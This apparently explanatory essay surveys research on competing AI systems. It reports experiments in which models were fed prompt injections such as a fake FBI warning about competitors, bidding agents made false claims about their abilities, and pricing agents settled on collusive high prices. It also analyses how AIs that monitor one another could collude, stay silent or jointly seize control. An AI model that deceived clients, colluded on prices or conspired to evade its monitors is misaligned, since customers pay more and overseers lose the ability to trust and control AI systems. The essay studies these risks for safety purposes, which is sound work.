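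In the simulation, a purchase has value only if it meets all the customer's requirements. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $10 on average and a restaurant with outdoor seating. A suitable meal is worth twice the average price, or $20, so a customer who pays $9 for it gains $11. A customer who pays $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses the $8, so an assistant has to ask about more than the price.

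When the search tool supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved close to the maximum total benefit for customers. With a more realistic search tool, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market reduced that benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

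The assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1, whose choices were the most even, still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. When offers differ in quality, sellers gain more from replying quickly than from improving their offers. A rival with a better or more honest offer puts little pressure on the others, because the buyer may never consider it.

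Bansal and colleagues also tested whether sellers could profit from dishonesty. They wrote deceptive descriptions for some businesses, with invented awards, fake customer reviews or warnings that nearby restaurants caused food poisoning. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, including a fake emergency message that told assistants to avoid competitors because of an FBI investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest seller.

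The researchers planted the deception themselves, and the sellers could not learn from their own results. The experiment therefore measures how well buyers resist manipulation, not whether competition makes sellers dishonest. But it suggests that sellers who could learn would gain almost nothing from these lies when the buyer is Sonnet 4.5, and could profit from them when the buyer is GPT-4o. With the same number of rivals, competition could therefore encourage either honesty or fraud, depending on the buyer.

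### Rivals without a referee

Unlike debate training, the market experiments had no judge trying to establish the truth and no critic rewarded for challenging a message. El and Zou's audience rewarded whichever message it found more persuasive, and neither competitor could respond to the other's message. A vending business could tell a competitor that its claim was false, but it earned nothing for doing so and had no referee to report the claim to. In Magentic Marketplace, the false warnings about food poisoning were aimed at rivals, and a buyer who believed them would punish honest businesses.

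Letting competitors challenge one another may not be enough. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) created 50 contests in which two models bid for a client's work. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. After each contest, GPT-4o also audited the bidders' statements against their profiles.

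The six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests with a single written bid, though they had not been told that they could deceive. The figure was still 80% to 92% when bidders could cross-examine each other over several rounds. Cross-examination may have helped so little partly because bidders did not know their competitors' real abilities. They could point out inconsistencies, but otherwise they had to guess which claims were false, and the client could not check their accusations.

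Ying and colleagues also had each model reflect on a contest afterward and rewrite its own instructions. Averaged over the six models, the share of contests won rose from about 6% to 37%, while the share with a false claim rose from 88% to 94%. The number of false claims per contest rose from 3.3 to 3.7. The researchers attribute the extra wins to more effective deception. But deception increased far less than the success rate, so the models may also have improved in other ways. Every version of the experiment involved competition, so it does not measure how often the models would have exaggerated to a client with no other bidder.

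Telling models to be truthful did not produce clearly honest winners. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest after revising its strategy under this instruction, but the auditor still found more than five deceptive claims per contest. In new contests, strategies developed under instructions to deceive worked better than those developed under instructions to be truthful. Qwen3-Max won every new contest with the former and 67% with the latter.

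Adding a judge can help, depending on the task and the kind of feedback. In another version of their experiment, Ma and colleagues added a judge that commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and originality after every round. The factuality score for persuasive essays rose from 0.26 to 0.36, still well below the 0.50 the models scored without the competitive prompt. But accuracy on the search questions fell from 20% to 10%. The researchers suggest that the judge's comments made the models converge on similar answers and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search requires. When the judge instead favoured particular models regardless of their work, the models resorted to flattery.

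Competition made human senders more informative in the laboratory experiment on persuasion. But in such games, the receiver knows how each sender's messages relate to the truth. Researchers could bring the sales task closer to those conditions by letting a rival read the product description and rewarding it only when it proves one of the seller's claims false. Comparing this setup with one where the rival only writes its own pitch, and with one where the seller has no rival, could separate the effect of competition from the effect of fact-checking.

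## Whether rival AIs would check one another or collude

In the market experiments, businesses gained nothing by reporting a competitor's lies. Several writers have proposed rewarding powerful AI systems for reporting one another, so that they would monitor each other when people no longer could. But the systems could instead collude by staying silent. The proposals rest mainly on argument and historical analogy. The theory of collusion is better developed, and economists have tested parts of it on AI systems that set prices.

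### Brin's reciprocal accountability

David Brin, a science-fiction author who trained as a physicist, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that powerful people preyed on everyone else for most of the past 6,000 years. He says the only remedy that has ever worked, though imperfectly, is making the powerful compete under rules, as lawyers do in court and companies do in markets. He calls this reciprocal accountability.

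Brin doubts that developers can build reliable ethical laws into AIs. In a 2023 interview for a podcast by the engineering company Jacobs, he said that superintelligent beings would interpret such laws however they liked, as lawyers do. He would have people use AIs against AIs, just as someone attacked by a lawyer hires another lawyer. He expects that soon only AIs will be fast enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating. His method might keep working as AIs improve, because the AIs doing the watching would improve too.

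Brin's plan depends on AIs having separate identities, because nobody can hold an AI responsible if it can split into many copies or merge with its rivals. He proposes that every advanced AI keep a "Soul Kernel", an identifying core stored in one piece of hardware. Customers and other AIs could query the kernel to verify an AI's identity, and refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. He prefers hardware to a registration code because clever AIs could forge a code.

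The AIs would also need a reason to report one another. Brin suggests rewarding them with memory, processing power or physical resources for reports that prevent harm. And they would have to be roughly equal in strength, because a weak AI could not detect a much stronger one's schemes or resist its retaliation.

Rewarding AIs for reporting one another can conflict with keeping their power balanced. If each successful report increased an AI's computing power by 5%, an AI that made 48 more successful reports than an initially equal rival would end up more than ten times as powerful. Rewards that an AI could not turn into power would avoid this, but they might motivate it less.

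Rewarding accusations also encourages false ones, as the critics in debate training showed, so someone has to judge which accusations are true. Brin doesn't define the courts that would do this. He sees it as an advantage that people need not define misbehaviour beforehand, but this makes the judge's job harder. In a human court, the judge can usually follow both lawyers' arguments. A court for AIs that think faster than people would need either arguments simple enough for people to check or AI judges, which would also need monitoring.

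Brin concedes some of this. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026), he writes that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to compete sincerely, and that every competitive system fails unless something makes and enforces its rules. He hopes AIs will choose such a system because competitive societies have been more creative than hierarchies. In the earlier essay, he wrote of his plan as a whole, "I don't know that it will work."

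### The 2015 case for many AIs

OpenAI's founders made a related argument at its launch in December 2015. The founding statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), called for AI to be an extension of individual human wills and as widely distributed as safety allowed. The journalist Steven Levy asked the co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought the greater danger was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

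Brin wants AIs to police one another. Altman's argument relies instead on the people who control the AIs, so it works only if owners can control their AIs, most owners are well-meaning, and defenders can stop an attack before it does irreparable harm.

That month, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked the argument. Alexander imagined people in the 1920s who feared that one country would monopolise the atomic bomb, and so sent every household instructions for building one from car parts. Everyone then had the same weapon, but a bomb assembled wrongly would usually blow up half the world, and careless people destroyed the world.

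The number of good owners matters less when a single failure to stop a bad one would be catastrophic. Suppose a million people have powerful AIs and one in a thousand of them attempts a catastrophe. If the other AIs stop 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one of the thousand succeeds is still 63%. The same success rate would be excellent against crimes that do limited damage.

Alexander also objected that arguing over who will use AI assumes that people will be able to control it. If developers cannot yet control a powerful system, giving it to everyone increases the number of uncontrolled systems. He accepted that wide distribution makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because there would then be many AIs of similar ability. But if one system could get far ahead in weeks, the others would be too weak to check it.

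### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes having untrusted AI systems check one another's answers. Many AI safety researchers dismissed such schemes because they expected superintelligent systems to collude. Drexler used an argument from his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence* to answer them in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

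He argues that collusion depends on conditions that designers can change:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that survives if some refuse to join | A plot that one refusal ruins |
| Systems with similar histories and goals | Systems with different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Limited channels between systems |
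| Repeated decisions that the others can see | Single decisions that the others can't see |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it |

In Drexler's design, several AIs compete to propose plans and criticise them. People choose a plan with advice from other AIs that compete to find problems. Specialised systems then carry out the plan in small steps, while others monitor the work and report to people. Each system would be a fixed model that answers one question and keeps no memory of earlier ones, so it could not reward another system for past cooperation.

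If AI systems decide independently, having more of them makes it less likely that all will keep quiet about a flaw in a plan. Suppose each AI that knows of the flaw has a 95% chance of keeping quiet. The chance that all of them do is 90% with two AIs and 36% with twenty.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements can resist collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. But his argument depends on the systems making largely independent decisions, and on people recognising a true report when they receive one. One honest critic among twenty achieves little if the other nineteen can persuade the judge that it is wrong.

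Developers also have to build systems this way. Drexler expects them to, because diverse critics improve quality and fixed models give stable results. But many customers want AI agents that remember earlier work, run for long periods and communicate with other agents, which are the conditions in the left-hand column. The agents running businesses in the Vending-Bench Arena operated under all of these conditions, and some proposed fixing prices by email.

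### When collusion lasts

Two sellers can collude without communicating if each expects the other to punish undercutting. Suppose each earns 10 per round when both keep prices high and 4 when both compete. A seller that undercuts the other earns 18 in that round, but both then compete in every later round.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much each seller cares about the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, for example, 10 next round is worth 9 today. Let C be the profit from colluding, D the profit from defecting once and N the profit from competing. Colluding forever is worth C/(1 − δ), and defecting now is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion can last if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

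δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The threshold for δ is 8/14, or about 0.57. If δ is 0.5, colluding is worth 20 and defecting 22, so collusion fails. If δ is 0.6, colluding is worth 25 and defecting 24, so collusion holds. Patience makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it, because competing in every round is also an equilibrium.

The calculation assumes that each seller always notices when the other defects. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend it to a seller whose defection is noticed with probability ρ. The threshold becomes

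δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N)).

A seller that can undercut secretly has less to fear, so it takes more patience to resist the temptation. Other changes to the game also raise the threshold:

| Change to the example | Lowest δ at which collusion can last |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| The rival notices half of all defections | 0.73 |
| The rival notices a tenth of all defections | 0.93 |
| An outsider has a 20% chance each round of ending the collusion | 0.71 |
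| A defector also earns a reward of 10 for reporting the collusion | 0.75 |

Short interactions undermine collusion because sellers have little future profit to lose by competing. If every round has a 50% chance of being the last, even a perfectly patient seller should value the next round only half as much as the current one, which is below the 0.57 threshold. If both sellers know which round is the last, they will compete in it because no punishment can follow. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

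Each seller has to meet its own threshold for patience, so one impatient seller can end the collusion. Adding sellers also makes collusion harder to sustain in the simplest textbook case, where sellers share the profit equally, a defector takes all of it for one round, and competition then leaves everyone with nothing. With n sellers, the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which rises from 0.5 with two sellers to 0.95 with twenty.

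The same calculation applies to AIs that could report one another's misconduct, except that people have to arrange the reward for breaking a pact of silence. In a market, the reward comes automatically, because customers buy from the defector. If the AIs are patient, the reward for reporting may have to be large. In the example, if δ is 0.95, it has to exceed 106 to make defection worthwhile, more than ten rounds of profit from colluding.

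The formula also shows that Brin's proposal conflicts with Drexler's. Brin wants AIs to inspect one another's operations to spot wrongdoing, but Drexler wants them to see little of one another's decisions, because colluders use the same visibility to catch and punish defectors. A partial solution would be to let AIs inspect one another but report in secret to people. A colluding group might notice that a member had reported it, but it would not know which one to punish.

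### What pricing agents do

Economists have studied collusion between AI systems mostly through pricing. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two simple learning programs could arrive at high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. According to Keppo and colleagues, the result held when the programs' costs or demand differed and when the number of firms changed. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models also keep prices high under differently worded prompts, and that they may settle on high prices faster than learning programs do.

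These studies mostly paired identical or nearly identical agents, while real companies use different models, data and objectives. Keppo and colleagues tested whether agents still collude despite such differences. Their main agent was a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, instructed to maximise its long-run profit. In each round it set a price for a product that cost $1 to supply. It received data on its own past prices, sales and profits, and usually on its rival's past prices. It was not told how demand depended on price and could not send messages.

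With two sellers, the competitive price was about $1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was about $1.92. The researchers ran each arrangement ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. The prompts gave "patient" models a δ of 0.95 and "short-sighted" ones a δ of 0.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until prices converged |
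|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | $1.47 | About 0% | 159 |
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two models, only one with full price data | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Did not converge |
| A patient model and a frozen Q-learning program | $1.51 | 2% | Did not converge |
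| A 32-billion and a 14-billion-parameter model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient models | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient models | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient models | $1.51 | 3% | Did not converge |

Two patient models raised their prices most of the way to the level that would maximize their combined profit. Nobody had told them to collude, but their written reasoning often mentioned stability and avoiding a price war. Keppo and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not explain how the models reached their decisions. The researchers measure collusion by its results, because customers pay the higher price whatever the reason for it.

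Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but did not eliminate it. According to the formula, one seller with a δ of 0, which ignores future profits, should end collusion, yet prices stayed 10% above the competitive level. This is partly because even a short-sighted seller does best to charge more when its rival's price is high. In one typical run, the patient model charged about $1.65 and the short-sighted model charged $1.60, somewhat more than the most profitable immediate reply, which is about $1.55 by the paper's demand formula.

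Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program disrupts collusion entirely, because neither can interpret the other's signals, but their price data support a weaker conclusion. When the Q-learning program was still learning, prices ended up 8% above the competitive level, about the same as when one model lacked its rival's prices. For pairs that never converged, the researchers averaged the lower of the two final prices, which makes the increase look smaller.

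The figures for larger groups need a similar correction. Keppo and colleagues compare every group with the $1.47 benchmark, but competition should push prices lower as the number of sellers grows. If the larger groups faced the standard demand settings, their competitive prices would be about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were 46% above these levels with three sellers, 23% with four and 15% with five. Three sellers reached the price that would maximise their joint profit. Adding a fourth and a fifth helped customers, though using the $1.47 benchmark for every group overstates how much.

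A difference in model size barely reduced collusion. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so prices took longer to settle but ended up nearly as high as with two models of equal size. This matters for Drexler's proposal because a developer might think that a large model and a small one are diverse enough to check each other. Differences in objectives and information weakened collusion more.

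The main results also held with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model from OpenAI, and its pricing responded to an instruction to avoid collusion. Companies may therefore be able to prevent some accidental collusion with a prompt, though those that profit from high prices have little reason to write one.

Some evidence comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Keppo and colleagues also connect their result on price data to the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. That case targeted information sharing between competitors.

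Price is unusually easy to collude on because it is a single number that rivals can often see, and each seller soon learns how a change affected its profit. AIs plotting against people would have to coordinate more complicated actions with less feedback. But keeping quiet about a rival's misconduct could be even easier than colluding on price, since an AI only has to do nothing.

### Whether smarter systems would cooperate anyway

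Some hope that people could play AIs off against one another even if none of the AIs is good. As *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* describes it, AIs misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too. They would have no loyalty to each other, so people could put them in situations where each gains by betraying the others.

The standard objection is that AIs with different aims may still collude. Suppose two AIs have unrelated goals, and each values complete control of the world's resources at 1 and being shut down at 0. If people are likely to shut both down, the AIs would gain by seizing control together and tossing a coin for it, because each would then expect 0.5. The deal would be worthless to them only if each valued the other's victory at −1, which would bring the expected value down to 0. Developers cannot yet specify models' aims precisely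 enough to make two models' aims exactly opposed.

Critics add that AIs much smarter than people might cooperate in ways people have not foreseen. If each AI could predict whether the others would keep a bargain, they might not need repeated dealings or threats to cooperate. People could not join such a bargain because they could not predict the AIs nearly as well.

Drexler's supporters can answer that the coin toss is a risky deal. Suppose the takeover has a 60% chance of success, each AI has a 50% chance of winning the toss, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will honour the result. The plan is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 to each of them, and an AI would do better to report it if people credibly offered more than that. If the AIs could prove to each other that they would keep the bargain, the plan would be worth 0.30, and people would have to offer more than 0.30.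 An AI that needs only modest resources would be easier to win over, because a safe reward could give it most of what it wants.

Whether AIs would collude also depends on what kind of systems they are. An AI with long-term plans for the world has something to bargain over, while a system that only answers the question it is given may not, however intelligent its answers. Drexler thinks systems of the second kind could do much of the useful work. Collusion is therefore a stronger objection to Brin's plan, which calls for AIs with lasting identities and interests of their own. Brin needs these so that rewards and punishments can affect the AIs, but they also give an AI a reason to value a long partnership with its rivals.

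### Selection for ruthless systems

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition might favour harmful systems even without collusion. Natural selection can work without genes, as long as there is variation, traits carry over from one generation to the next, and those traits affect how widely their bearers spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and abandon those that lose customers or contracts. If deceiving people or acquiring power gives a system an edge, companies and armies under pressure to compete will tend to adopt systems that do so.

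A small advantage can be enough for ruthless AI systems to outnumber scrupulous ones. If 1% of deployed systems are ruthless and their numbers grow 10% faster than the others' in each product cycle, the ratio of ruthless to scrupulous systems rises by 10% per cycle. The ruthless systems become the majority after 49 cycles, which takes a little over 12 years at four cycles a year.

Selection could change the aims of the AI population as a whole even if each system's own aims stay the same. The change could be for better or worse, because selection favours whatever traits the competition rewards.

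Brin could reply that markets and courts also select among competitors, and that a fraudster does well only where fraud goes unpunished. In the example, the ruthless systems lose their advantage if people remove one in eleven of them each cycle because of rivals' reports. At a higher rate of removal, they decline. But the reports have to be accurate, and the people who act on them must be willing to remove profitable systems. A government that benefits from a ruthless military AI may not be willing to remove it.

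AI development also leaves people more control than natural selection does. Farmers have bred docile cattle for thousands of years, and developers could likewise choose which versions of an AI system to build on. Hendrycks argues that competition between developers weakens this control, because a developer that rejects a ruthless but effective system may lose to one that accepts it. The experiments with sales pitches and vending businesses do not establish how large an advantage ruthlessness gives.

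If AIs could reach reliable agreements, they might stop a race that would leave them all worse off. But the same ability would help them collude against people, so whether a society should want its AIs to cooperate well depends on how many of them share its aims.

### Copies that share aims and errors

A company that wanted a hundred AIs to watch one another could run a hundred copies of its best model. The copies would share the model's blind spots and probably any harmful aim it had. Suppose each of ten watchers has a 20% chance of noticing a certain kind of misconduct. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 89%. If they all notice or miss the same things, it remains 20%. If they behave identically half the time and independently the other half, the chance is 55%.

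The games and debates described earlier suggest that this is a real problem. KataGo's self-play left it vulnerable to the ring attack, and a panel of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Shared aims would be worse than shared errors, because a copy that noticed another's misconduct might approve of it, and the two would not need a bargain or a threat to help each other.

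Drexler accepts that developers should treat several copies of a system as a single source of information. He would give the roles of proposer and critic to different systems, and would limit communication even between copies so they can't coordinate on anything new. Brin's identity checks help less with copies, because separate names and hardware show which copy acted but don't give the copies different aims.

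Using models from several companies would help to the extent that the companies train them differently. The models may still share a bias, which was also the main weakness of competing advisers. A monitor can also be too different from the model it watches. A Q-learning program disrupted a language model's pricing partly because it could not follow the model's signals, but a monitor has to understand such signals to report them.

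### People caught in the contest

Rivalry could also harm people who are not part of it. Two evenly matched AIs might stop each other from taking over but still do great damage in the process, as warring states do to the civilians between them. Each would have reason to build up weapons and computing power in case the other did so first.

The harm could begin before the systems are powerful, while their developers compete to build them. Alexander described a race between a careful "Dr. Good" and a careless "Dr. Amoral", who wins because he skips testing. Publishing Dr. Good's research lets Dr. Amoral use it immediately. If a balance of power requires several developers to reach the frontier at about the same time, each has less time to make its system safe. The competitors Brin describes face the same pressure unless the rules penalise rushing.

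Brin answers that competition harms bystanders when it has no rules. Lawsuits replace feuds, and markets replace plunder, because courts or governments punish people who go outside them. This would work for AIs only if there were an authority that even the strongest AI could not defy. A coalition of the other AIs might be that authority if it were more powerful than any single member and kept people's interests among its aims.

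Some economists think that even a selfish AI would have reasons for restraint. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues from a simple model that, under surprisingly weak conditions, an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of taking everything. The argument draws partly on competition between jurisdictions, in which a ruler who takes too much loses subjects and their wealth to a neighbour. It also draws on the idea that a ruler with a lasting stake in everything its subjects produce gains when they prosper. If people produce 100 a year, a ruler that seizes it all and ruins them gets 100 once. A ruler that takes 40 every year, and values each year's takings at 95% of the previous year's, gets the equivalent of 800 today.

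This restraint could still leave people much worse off, since they would keep only 60% of what they produced. It would also depend on people producing something useful to the AI. If machines could do the same work for less, a neighbouring AI would gain little by attracting people, and the AI ruling them would lose little by taking everything.
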